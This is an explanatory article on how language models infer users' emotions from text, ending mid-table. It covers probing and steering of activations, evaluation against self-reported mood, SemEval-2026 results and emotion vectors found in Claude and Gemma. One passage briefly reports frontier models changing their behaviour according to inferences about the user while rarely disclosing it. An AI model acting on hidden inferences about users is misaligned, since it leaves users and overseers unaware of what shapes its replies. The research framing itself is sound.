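# How language models infer users' emotions from text, and what they should do with the inference

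## What it means for a language model to infer a user's emotion

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and developers turn such models into chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude with further training. The messages people send to these chatbots often show something of their mood. For example, a user might write, "Third time I'm asking. It's due at nine and nothing works." The message names no emotion, but most readers would suppose that the writer is frustrated and short of time, and a chatbot may well open its reply with an apology and keep the rest brief.

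Saying that a language model infers a user's emotion can mean at least three things. The model may be able to report the emotion, for example by answering "frustrated" when someone asks what the writer feels. Its internal state may encode the emotion while it processes the message, whether or not anybody asks. Or the model may use that information in its reply, meaning that the reply would be different without it. None of these claims implies the next, and an experiment that supports one can leave the others unresolved.

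### Emotions in people and emotions in text

An affective state is a person's emotional condition at a given time. Researchers describe it either by naming emotions, such as anger or joy, or by rating it on a few scales, usually valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is).

The scales draw heavily on the work of the psychologist James Russell. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980), he had 36 students sort 28 mood words into eight categories, then arrange the categories in a circle with opposites facing each other. The words formed a ring around two axes, one from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleepiness to arousal. "Frustrated" and "distressed" landed close together, in the quarter that combines displeasure with high arousal. When 343 students rated their own current moods, the words formed a similar pattern, although its two main dimensions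 accounted for only 45.8% of the variance. A later review, *The Two General Activation Systems of Affect* (1999), found the two-factor structure robust but the fit to a circle loose, partly because the dimensions are not entirely independent.

On these scales, the invented message has low valence and high arousal. That description is fair but coarse, because "afraid" and "angry" fall in the same quarter as "frustrated", and a frightened person needs a different reply from an angry one.

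Distress means a strongly unpleasant state that may call for help. It includes suicidal crisis but is much broader. Low-arousal states such as numb despair also count, even though Russell's students put the word "distressed" on the high-arousal side. Someone who writes about a nine o'clock deadline and a broken file is probably frustrated, but the message isn't enough to tell whether they are in distress.

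Felt emotion is what the writer experiences, expressed emotion is what the text conveys, and perceived emotion is what a reader attributes to the writer, and the three can differ. The person who sent the invented message might be calm and just type bluntly, or might have pasted in a colleague's complaint. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of a speaker who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but the speaker could be a newsreader passing on information.

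A chatbot that has only the text can, at best, infer a perceived emotion. To check whether it matches the felt emotion, a researcher needs information from the writer, typically a self-report label, which is an emotion name or rating that the writer gives for their own text.

### From word lists to user models

The simplest way for a computer to estimate emotion from text is to count words. LIWC's *How It Works* describes a long-established program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, that compares each word of a text with more than 100 built-in dictionaries and calculates what percentage of the words match each one. A 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5% for positive emotion.

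The method makes obvious mistakes, such as counting "mad" as anger in "he's mad for her". These tend to cancel out over a long text but not over a short one, and LIWC's developers advise scepticism about results from anything under 25 to 50 words. The invented message has eleven words, none of them an emotion word. Mohammad's survey contains a similar example, "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which conveys frustration without any overtly negative word. Sentiment analysis became a research field around the turn of the century with programs that classified customer reviews as positive or negative, and researchers later extended it to emotions.

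A second line of work came from engineering. In *Affective Computing*, Picard (1997) named a field and defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". Picard treats recognising emotions, expressing them and "having" them as separate abilities, and keeps "having" in quotation marks. In *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion*, Picard wanted machines to recognise states including frustration and distress, using evidence from users' own reports and their expressions at the time.

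In the retrospective *Affective Computing*, Picard (2010) recalled finding more than a hundred definitions of emotion in the psychological literature and a heavy reliance on questionnaires that psychologists knew to be unreliable. Self-report labels are still imperfect, but they remain the closest thing to a direct record of felt emotion.

In all this work, researchers set out to build an emotion detector, but something like one might also arise unintentionally in a general-purpose chatbot. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) described how ChatGPT, writing in Portuguese, addressed a user in the masculine while advising on clothes for a formal event, then switched to the feminine once the user mentioned a dress. They conjectured that the network contains a "User Model", meaning information about the user that it represents internally and may use in its answers.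 They thought this model could include the user's mental state, but expected simpler facts such as age or nationality to be critical.

They had found no specific sign of a user model in any large system, and they acknowledged that a giant table of word-sequence statistics would also switch to the feminine after "dress". Similarly, the chatbot that apologises to the frustrated user may have learned only that "sorry" often follows "third time I'm asking". Researchers have to examine a model's internals to tell whether it represents the user's frustration or has only learned such word patterns.

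### Tokens, layers, activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list, using the lists of earlier tokens. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. From the last token's final list, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

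The number of layers and the length of each token's list vary by model. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of Llama 2 in which each token's list holds 5,120 numbers. None of those numbers has a label such as "frustration".

A probe is a simple classifier or direction that reads a property from activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives an easy example. To learn whether the first hidden layer of a translation model registers that its input is English or French, a researcher feeds that layer's activations to a small classifier and trains it on examples with known answers. If it learns to tell the languages apart, the activations carry the information. For emotion the labels would be "frustrated" and "not frustrated", and a common form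 of probe is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one learned weight per number, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model itself stays unchanged throughout.

Steering temporarily changes the model's activations. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes the standard method. Researchers average the activations over one set of texts, such as frustrated messages, and subtract the average over a contrasting set, such as calm ones. The difference $v$ is a direction in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of it while the model is running, $h' = h + \alpha v$, pushes the model toward the first set, and researchers observe how the output changes. A direction associated with one emotion concept is called an emotion vector. Ablation is the reverse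 operation, which removes whatever part of the activations lies along a direction.

### What each claim needs

Evidence that a model can report a writer's emotion is easy to collect. A researcher shows the model a message, asks what the writer feels, and compares the answer with a label. This works even on models whose internals are not public.

Asking a model what a user is feeling changes its computation. The model may then infer an emotion that it would never have inferred while trying to fix the user's file. Some activations must encode "frustrated" when the model writes that word, but the claim that a model encodes the user's emotion is about the ordinary case, in which nobody has asked.

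Probing can have the same problem. Chen and colleagues looked for a model's representation of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but not emotion. They trained one set of probes after appending "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to the conversation, which is close to asking the model for the attribute. A second set, trained at the end of the user's own message, was nearly as accurate and provides better evidence of encoding.

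A probe also has to beat a floor, which is the score that simple features of the text reach without any access to the model's activations. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe picked the right emotion out of ten 63.6% of the time, against 10% for guessing, but a classifier given only which words the texts contained set the floor at 54.6%. Only the nine-point difference between the probe and that classifier suggests that the model has inferred more than the vocabulary alone reveals.

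A model can also encode an emotion that it doesn't report when asked. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) compared probes with direct questions on seven emotion categories. When asked, the smallest Qwen3 model tested named the right emotion 51% of the time, while a probe on its final layer identified it 72% of the time. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the gap narrowed to 79% versus 81%. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the probe could learn the labelling conventions from training examples and the questioned model had none. The labels also came from another language model, so the figures measure agreement with that model, not with the people who wrote the posts.

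*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) studied models' own states rather than users', and found a sharper split between those states and what the models said about them. The experiments injected states such as pain, sadness and fear into models' activations. A classifier could identify the injected state almost perfectly, but the models' answers to questions about it hardly changed.

Overclaiming is easiest when moving from evidence that a model encodes information to the claim that it uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that activations can hold information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) provides direct evidence of this. It compared models trained on ordinary data with models trained on control data in which a linguistic property, such as tense,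 did not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

To show that a model uses an inferred emotion, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answer changes. One option is to change the message, but it is hard to change its emotion without also changing its facts. Suppose a chatbot replies more briefly to the invented message than to a leisurely version of the same request. It may be responding to frustration or to the deadline, "due at nine", which would justify a short answer even to a calm user.

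The other option is to intervene on the activations. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) did this with two small Qwen models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* and found that a model can encode emotion while making little use of it. Using only eight emotion scores per tweet, a probe could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% and 91% accuracy. But removing the emotion directions from the activations reduced the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions that disturbed the activations equally. On sentences from movie reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

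A small loss after removal could mean that the models mostly rely on something else, or that they hold spare copies of the information that the removal missed. The second explanation is plausible because *From Encoding to Generation* found emotion spread over many partly redundant dimensions. Steering has the opposite weakness, since it shows that intervening on a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction without the intervention.

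A model can also use an inference about a user's emotion without reporting it. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who they inferred the user was, and rarely mentioned doing so. If the same holds for emotion, searching a chatbot's replies for phrases like "you sound frustrated" will miss most of the cases in which the model acts on an inferred emotion.

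### Why predicting text rewards tracking emotion

The first stage of training gives good reason to expect encoding, at least. In this stage, a model sees a stretch of mostly human-written text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, so it tends to preserve whatever helps the model predict that token.

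Inferring a writer's emotion helps a language model predict text, because emotion affects what people write next. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) gives the example of a frustrated customer, who will phrase a response differently from a satisfied one. An estimate of the customer's mood adds no information to the text the model derives it from, but it lets the model treat many different wordings alike. People show frustration in thousands of wordings and then go on in similar ways, such as with shorter sentences, sharper demands or a threat to leave. One internal quantity that represents frustration can serve all of those cases, including wordings that were not in the model's training data.

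This argument is about incentives, and a model could still rely on many separate phrase associations, but evidence from larger models suggests otherwise. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion vectors that respond to messages evoking an emotion without naming it. These vectors also respond differently when the only change in a message is the number of milligrams of a painkiller the user has taken.

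None of this means that the model feels anything. Picard already separated recognising an emotion from having one. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns in the model's own behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion, and they stress that these do not imply subjective experience. The model's representation of the user's emotion bears even less on whether the model has experience. If a probe reads "frustrated" from the model's activations after the invented message, that is evidence about how the model represents the writer, and a system with no experience could produce the same reading.

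## Choosing a standard of truth and measuring accuracy from text

Suppose a model reads the message about the nine o'clock deadline and answers "frustrated". To mark that answer right or wrong, a tester needs a reference label. The tester can show the message to other people and use the emotion most of them name, which is a label for perceived emotion. Or the tester can ask the writer what they felt, which gives a self-report label that should be closer to felt emotion.

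This choice can change a study's result. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot randomised trial, compared a general chatbot with one that teaches mindfulness skills drawn from dialectical behaviour therapy. The sentiment of participants' writing improved more with the therapy chatbot, but their emoji mood ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. A pilot trial may be too small to detect a real difference in mood, and an emoji is a coarse scale. Still, a developer who measured only the wording would have reported an advantage that users' own ratings did not clearly support.

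### Datasets with readers' labels

Most emotion datasets use readers' labels because it is easy to hire people online to label existing text. GoEmotions, a widely used dataset from 2020, consists of Reddit posts that outside annotators labelled with 27 emotions plus "neutral". A model that does well on it has learned to match the labels readers give. Matching readers is a sensible target for a chatbot that should respond as an attentive stranger would, but a high score doesn't support the claim that the chatbot can detect when its users are upset.

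EmoBank, from 2017, has ratings of valence and arousal instead of named emotions, and it separates the reader's perspective from the writer's. But the "writer" ratings come from outsiders who estimated what the writer felt, so they still measure perceived emotion.

*From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting* (Noor, Latif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders' ratings of a writer's emotions help a model predict the writer's own ratings. The researchers trained a small language model first on EmoBank's writer-perspective ratings and then on self-ratings. Its correlation with people's own ratings was 0.643 for valence and 0.473 for arousal, compared with 0.661 and 0.450 for their main model, which skipped the EmoBank stage. The outsiders' ratings added very little. EmoBank's sentences also come from different kinds of text, so the difference in perspective is only one possible reason.

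Labels that come from another language model, like Zhang and Zhong's, are one more step away from the writer.

### Emotion words and experienced mood

Before chatbots were common, many researchers tried to infer people's moods from their posts by counting emotion words, as LIWC does. *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier* (Warren, 2019) describes a typical study, which found more positive words in morning tweets. The usual interpretation was that most people are in a better mood in the morning.

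Studies that also asked people how they felt give little support to that kind of inference. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared word frequencies with self-reported emotion for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users. The correlations were statistically significant but only between 0.1 and 0.2, so one measure accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in the other. With rare exceptions, the link was just as weak among participants who said they often expressed emotions on social media.

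The weak link could mean that posts contain little information about mood, or that word counts are a poor way to extract it. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing word counts with human judgements of participants' Facebook posts (*Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, 2019). In three of the six statistical models on which they ran simulations, emotion words were related to feelings in the opposite direction to the one expected. But human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were predicted how participants felt in every analysis. So the posts contained information about mood that the word counts missed. This is probably the best reason to expect a language model, which processes the whole post, to do better than a dictionary.

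Sun, Kern and colleagues studied speech in *The Language of Well-Being* (2020). For a week, 185 people wore a recorder that sampled their everyday conversation, and they reported their positive and negative emotions four times a day. The researchers tested whether each person's words changed when they felt better or worse than was usual for them. In an earlier conference summary of 1,530 observations, *Tracking Within-Person Emotion Fluctuations through Everyday Spoken Language* (2018), Sun, Schwartz and colleagues concluded that their findings cast doubt on LIWC's emotion dictionaries as measures of what people feel.

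Comparisons between people can still show a link. *Sharing feelings online* (Settanni and Marengo, 2015) found that among 201 Facebook users in northern Italy, those with more depression or anxiety expressed negative emotions more often. Both results can be true, since a person may write gloomily all month because they are depressed, while their wording on a given day gives little hint of whether they feel worse than the day before. A chatbot that has to notice a change in a particular user's mood faces the harder, within-person problem.

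Timing also makes accuracy harder to measure. *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users* compared the sentiment of Facebook updates about various activities with the moods that people in another study reported during those activities. Updates about chores were more positive than average (0.30 standard deviations above the mean), but people doing chores reported below-average mood (0.21 standard deviations below). This is probably because people write about chores before or after doing them, perhaps feeling some satisfaction at having finished.

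### Kappa and F1

Simple percentage agreement is a poor measure for emotions, because most emotions are absent from most texts. If an author marks 20 of 100 posts as sad, a program that never answers "sad" agrees with the author on 80 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance if both parties kept their own rates of answering "sad" but chose which posts to call sad independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

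Now suppose a model marks 30 of the same 100 posts as sad, and 12 of those are among the author's 20. The model and the author agree on those 12 and on the 62 posts that neither marked, so $p_o = 0.74$. By chance, they would both mark a post $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$ of the time and both leave it unmarked $0.8 \times 0.7 = 56\%$ of the time, so $p_e = 0.62$. That gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.32$$

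The model's 74% agreement is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The program that never answers "sad" gets a kappa of exactly 0.

Another common measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "sad" labels that the author also gave (12 of 30, or 0.40). Recall is the share of the author's sad posts that the model found (12 of 20, or 0.60). F1 here is 0.48, and it excludes the 62 posts that neither the author nor the model labeled sad. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the emotions, so a rare emotion like grief counts as much as joy.

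### Authors, readers and models on the same posts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, used these measures to compare human readers' and language models' labels with those of the people who wrote the texts. They recruited 123 US social media users, who uploaded 729 of their own posts. For each post, the writer chose from the 28 GoEmotions labels every emotion they believed it expressed.

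Six other people then labelled each post. Three were "in-group" readers, who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three were "out-group" readers, who differed from the author on at least two of these. Five models also labelled every post: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Within each group, the researchers kept the labels that a majority chose and scored them against the author's.

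| Labels from | Precision | Recall | Macro F1, 28 labels | Macro F1, 7 broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| In-group readers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Out-group readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

(Precision and recall are for the 28 labels.)

The models agreed with the authors more than the human readers did, but agreement was limited in every group. The median kappa across the emotions was 0.32 for the models, the same as in the worked example, 0.28 for in-group readers and 0.23 for out-group readers. Merging the 28 labels into seven broad categories raised the scores, but only to 0.54 for the models, so confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, explains only some of the errors.

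The models' advantage over in-group readers came entirely from recall. They found more of the authors' emotions, but their labels were no more likely to be right than those from people who shared the author's background. Some of the difference in recall may come from the voting. The five models were unanimous on 84% of decisions about whether a post expressed a given emotion, compared with 70% for people, so voting removes more of the people's labels. In-group readers' average recall was 0.39 individually and 0.29 after voting, although these are different kinds of averages and aren't strictly comparable. In-group readers did as well as the models or better on sadness, grief and curiosity.

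These scores should not be treated as the accuracy with which models infer felt emotion from text. People labelled what their own posts expressed, which is not quite the same as what they felt. Some posts were nearly a year old, so their writers may have misremembered what they meant. Only 44% of the posts were pure text. The rest included images, which both human readers and models could see. Li and colleagues also judged that 9.2% of the writers' labels had no reasonable basis in the post, but kept them because nobody else can verify what a writer meant. Writers' errors of memory or attention would lower every score, even a perfect reader's.

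The models are also old. A 2026 competition provides a test with a newer model and labels closer to felt emotion.

### Self-rated mood in SemEval-2026 Task 2

SemEval is a recurring series of public competitions in language processing. For Task 2 of the 2026 edition, Soni and colleagues released texts by US service-industry workers, collected over several years. The workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" and rated their own valence on a five-step scale and arousal on a three-step scale. About half the texts are short essays, and the rest are lists of feeling words. The training set has 2,764 entries from 137 people, and the test set has 1,737 entries from 91 people.

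These ratings are about as close to felt emotion as a text dataset gets, because the writers rated their own emotions when they provided the text. The question also makes emotion easier to infer than it is in a chatbot conversation, because people who have just been asked how they feel will usually mention it, while someone asking for help with a broken file may not.

With repeated entries from the same person, there are two ways to be accurate. Between-user correlation measures whether the system can tell people with a high average from people with a low one. Within-user correlation measures whether it can tell a person's better moments from their worse ones. The official score combines the two. Each correlation $r$ first becomes $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, its inverse hyperbolic tangent, which stretches the scale near 1, where correlations bunch up. The hyperbolic tangent then turns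 the average of the two $z$ values back into a correlation:

$$r_{\text{comp}} = \tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\text{within}} + z_{\text{between}})\right)$$

A good composite score can hide a complete failure to track either differences between users or changes within them. Noor and colleagues tried predicting each valence rating as the average of the same person's previous three, without using the text. The between-user correlation was 0.835 and the within-user correlation was −0.088, so the method failed to track changes in a person's valence, yet its composite was 0.507. This failure matters because about two thirds of the variation in valence, and more than four fifths of the variation in arousal, was within people.

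Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) describe the entry that placed first overall among 25 teams in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*. They gave GPT-5 labelled example texts and had it choose one of 15 descriptions, such as "somewhat sad" or "lively, enthusiastic", for each new text. They converted these descriptions to numbers. Their entry had the best arousal score and the sixth-best valence score. The table shows it beside the organisers' baseline and three simpler methods that Noor and colleagues ran on the same test entries.

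| Method | Valence (composite $r$) | Arousal (composite $r$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the person's last three ratings, no text | 0.507 | 0.457 |
| Organisers' baseline (linear model on BERT features) | 0.557 | 0.299 |
| Linear model on weighted word counts | 0.584 | 0.424 |
| DistilBERT, trained on the task's data | 0.659 | 0.440 |
| Winning entry (GPT-5) | 0.667 | 0.554 |

The word-count model is a better minimum standard than the organisers' baseline because it scores higher on both scales. The winner beats the baseline by a wide margin, especially on arousal, but GPT-5 beats the word-count model by only 0.083 on valence. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, almost matches GPT-5 on valence once trained on this data. *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Tee, 2026) describes another entry, which combined an older language model with an emotion dictionary. It averaged 0.547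 over the two scales, compared with about 0.61 for the winner.

Using a stronger model didn't help much either. On the development data, Hryhoryeva and colleagues ran the same prompting method with the open model GPT-OSS 120B and with GPT-5. Switching to GPT-5 raised the valence correlation from 0.647 to 0.670 but lowered the arousal correlation from 0.370 to 0.359. GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better. Still, if reading ability were the main limit, GPT-5 should have improved the results more. I suspect much of the remaining error comes from what writers leave out and how they use the scale, though this comparison doesn't measure that.

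Hryhoryeva and colleagues report that users who also appear in the training data ("seen" users) drove most of the arousal result. GPT-5's examples for a seen user were that person's own earlier texts and ratings, while its examples for anyone else were random texts by other people. The researchers think the seen users helped because more of these personal examples were available at test time.

The examples are a more likely explanation than seen users being easier to predict. Noor and colleagues' main model, which learned from the same training data but was given no examples at test time, scored lower on arousal for seen users (0.374) than for new users (0.541). The examples give the model a record of how a particular person uses the scale. A chatbot usually has no such record because its users don't rate their moods, so 0.554 is probably too high an estimate for a chatbot meeting a new user.

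### Why text did not help to forecast change

In another part of the competition, entrants predicted the change in valence and arousal between a person's latest entry and their next one. Hryhoryeva and colleagues won this too, with correlations of 0.675 for valence and 0.683 for arousal. Their small neural network received no text, only recent ratings and a few learned numbers for each user. The organisers' simplest baseline, a linear model given only the latest rating, reached 0.615 and 0.670. When the organisers added text features to that baseline, its correlations fell to 0.430 and 0.405.

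It would be easy to conclude that mood follows a predictable path that text doesn't reveal. A duller explanation accounts for most of the result. Someone who has just given the highest possible rating can only stay there or go down, and someone at the bottom can only stay or go up. If consecutive ratings have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between the current rating and the coming change is

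$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Noor and colleagues found that a person's consecutive ratings were almost uncorrelated, at 0.004 for valence and −0.049 for arousal. With $\rho = 0$, the formula gives about −0.71. Pooling everyone's entries raises $\rho$ to 0.337 for valence and 0.239 for arousal, and the formula gives −0.58 and −0.62. A linear model should therefore be able to score between 0.58 and 0.71 by flipping the sign, without any insight into the person. The baseline's scores of 0.615 and 0.670 are in that range.

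Text adds little here because it mainly indicates the current mood, and the forecasting system already has the current rating. A chatbot doesn't have that rating, and Noor and colleagues' forecasts from text alone reached only 0.290 for valence and 0.199 for arousal.

The test also had only 46 cases, one per person. With so few, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.675 runs from about 0.48 to 0.81, so the winner's lead over the simple baseline could easily be luck. Hryhoryeva and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences on the leaderboard.

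### Sarcasm, culture and restrained writers

Sarcasm can mislead readers. Li and colleagues give the example "I love morning classes", which could express joy or annoyance, and a stranger often can't tell which. Models can understand sarcasm when they have the context. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which GPT-4 performed about as well as adults on short stories involving sarcasm and white lies. Those stories describe the situation, which a single post often leaves out. Many of the posts on which readers and authors disagreed most came from Reddit discussions, and the readers had not seen the rest of the thread.

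There is much less evidence about culture. In-group readers did better than out-group readers, but only slightly before voting, with an F1 of 0.30 against 0.28. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race changed the models' labels but didn't improve them much, and the median F1 per post stayed at 0.4. All of this evidence, like the SemEval data, concerns people in the United States writing in English. The 2026 survey lists the lack of sufficient cross-cultural validation as one of the main unresolved problems with using language models as psychological instruments. A developer who wants to deploy emotion inference in Japan or Nigeria would need self-report labels from that country.

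Some writers reveal little of what they feel. One author in Li and colleagues' study posted "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. A reader could hardly have inferred all three from the text. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that contained clear emotional cues. The models' majority vote was "neutral" on only 0.1% of posts, compared with 6.3% for the authors and just over 4% for human readers.

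The SemEval data contains a similar mismatch. One worker wrote "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" and put their valence at the exact midpoint of the scale. The model predicted the maximum without that person's history, but matched their rating when given earlier examples. The worker may use the scale that way, or may have clicked the same box every time, which Hryhoryeva and colleagues list as a common problem with the data. We can't tell which from a self-report label. Across the development data, adding users' histories to otherwise similar GPT-OSS prompts cut the average valence error from 0.685 to 0.590 steps but raised the correlation only from 0.629 to 0.647. History seems to help mostly with predicting a person's usual ratings, and less with predicting when those ratings change.

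Models also misjudge strong emotions, in a direction that depends on the method. Hryhoryeva and colleagues noticed that prompted models tended to choose labels that were too strong, so they told the models to pick the weakest rating the text supported. Noor and colleagues' trained models instead made predictions too close to the middle of the scale. Their average error on arousal was 0.29 steps for moderate ratings but 0.80 for high ones, which were rare in the data. For valence, the error was largest on negative entries. A system with that bias will tend to underestimate distress, but its average score will barely show this because most entries are mild. Crisis-detection benchmarks test severe cases directly, but a tester using general mood data should report the error on very negative entries separately.

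## Finding emotion representations inside a model

GPT-5 can name a writer's mood fairly well when a researcher asks for it, but this doesn't show what happens inside a model that is working on something else, such as a broken file, and hasn't been asked about anyone's mood. To find out, researchers look for patterns in the activations that go with particular emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues published the most detailed search so far in April 2026, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other groups have tried different methods on open models. The groups broadly agree that emotion is easy to read from the middle of the network onwards, but their results appear to conflict on how much of the emotional information was already present in the words.

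### How to extract an emotion vector

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues used 171 words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. Collect text for each emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. That makes 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, body language, dialogue and circumstances.
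3. Run each story through the model, record the activations at every layer, and average them over all tokens from the 50th onwards. By then the emotion should be apparent.
4. Average the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, and subtract the average over all 171 emotions. Every emotion has the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes most of what the stories have in common, including the fences.
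5. Run emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, find the main directions in which their activations vary, and remove those directions from every emotion vector.

The researchers included the fifth step because the vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. The directions it removes are principal components. The first principal component of a set of points is the direction along which they vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. The researchers removed enough components, starting with the first, to account for half of the variation in the neutral dialogues.

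In symbols, let $a_s$ be the averaged activations for story $s$, let $S_e$ be the set of stories for emotion $e$, and let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be the neutral components, each of length 1. Then

$$m_e = \frac{1}{|S_e|}\sum_{s \in S_e} a_s, \qquad v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} m_{e'}, \qquad \hat{v}_e = v_e - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i \cdot v_e)\,u_i$$

and $\hat{v}_e$ is the emotion vector.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, the first tracking how formal a text is and the second how agitated it is. The average activations over stories about each emotion are (6, 3) for angry, (5, −1) for sad and (1, −2) for calm. Subtracting their mean, (4, 0), gives the emotion vectors (2, 3) for angry, (1, −1) for sad and (−3, −2) for calm.

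The calm stories happened to be less formal than the others, so the emotion vectors also reflect formality. A formal but calm letter might have activations (6, −2). We score it for each emotion by multiplying its activations by the matching numbers in that emotion's vector and adding the results. It gets 6 for angry, 8 for sad and −14 for calm, so the calm letter scores lowest for calm.

The neutral dialogues in this example vary only in formality, so their only component is (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 3), (0, −1) and (0, −2), and the letter now scores −6, 2 and 4, with the highest score for calm. Because the example has only two dimensions, removing one leaves a single line, on which sad and calm point the same way. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so many remain after the removal.

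The clean-up seems to matter less in Claude than in this example, because the researchers' main findings also held with the raw vectors. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

### Testing the vectors on other text

A vector that responded only to the stories would be useless, so Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on large collections of documents and chat logs. The passages each vector responded to most strongly illustrated the matching emotion. They also checked which output tokens each vector makes more likely. For the "desperate" vector, these include "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", although the stories used to find it were not supposed to contain the word "desperate". The model must have learned the link between the situations and the word during training.

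The test most relevant to inferring a user's emotion used twelve user messages, each implying one emotion without naming it. One user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice (desperate). Another's dog died that morning (sad), and a third has a burglar at the door and a phone that is almost out of battery (afraid). The researchers took the activations at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and measured their cosine similarity with each emotion vector. This is the score from the toy example divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The vector for the intended emotion tended to have a noticeably higher similarity than the others. The researchers show this in a chart where the matching pairs form a strong diagonal, but they give no accuracy figure.

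The test used only twelve messages, and they are blunt. The guilty user adds "I feel terrible" and the angry one "I want to scream", so a reader hardly needs to infer anything. Tests that hold the wording constant are much stricter. The "loving" vector also rose on all twelve messages, including the one about the burglar. A user in that situation would not be feeling loving, so at this position the vectors probably pick up some of the tone of the coming reply as well as the user's emotion.

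### The map of emotions

The researchers then compared the 171 vectors with one another. Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, point in similar directions, while those for opposites, such as joy and sadness, point in different directions. The first principal component of the vectors accounts for about a quarter of their variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for about 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones.

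The first two components look like valence and arousal, the axes that Russell's students produced by sorting mood words. Across the 45 of the 171 emotions that have human ratings from 1977, the first component correlates with rated valence at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

Sofroniew and colleagues call this result a sanity check and say it isn't particularly surprising, because a much simpler model of word meaning might arrange the emotions in a similar way. The correlations also concern emotion concepts, and a model can represent how emotions relate to each other accurately but still misjudge what a particular writer feels. In the SemEval competition, systems were much worse at estimating writers' arousal than their valence.

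### Repeating the procedure on an open model

Anthropic did not release the stories or the code, and outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations. Hollowell (2026) rebuilt the procedure for Google's Gemma-2-27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, following the original wherever it gave details. Hollowell used the base model, which Google had not yet trained to act as an assistant, so any structure in it can't come from teaching a chatbot to be sympathetic.

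Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new set of 205,200 stories from the same prompt. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion. None used the banned word. The main results come from layer 31 of 46, again about two thirds of the way through. The last column of the table is a control with no layers.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma, layer 31 | Gemma, word embeddings only |
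|---|---|---|---|
| Variation on first component | 26–27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
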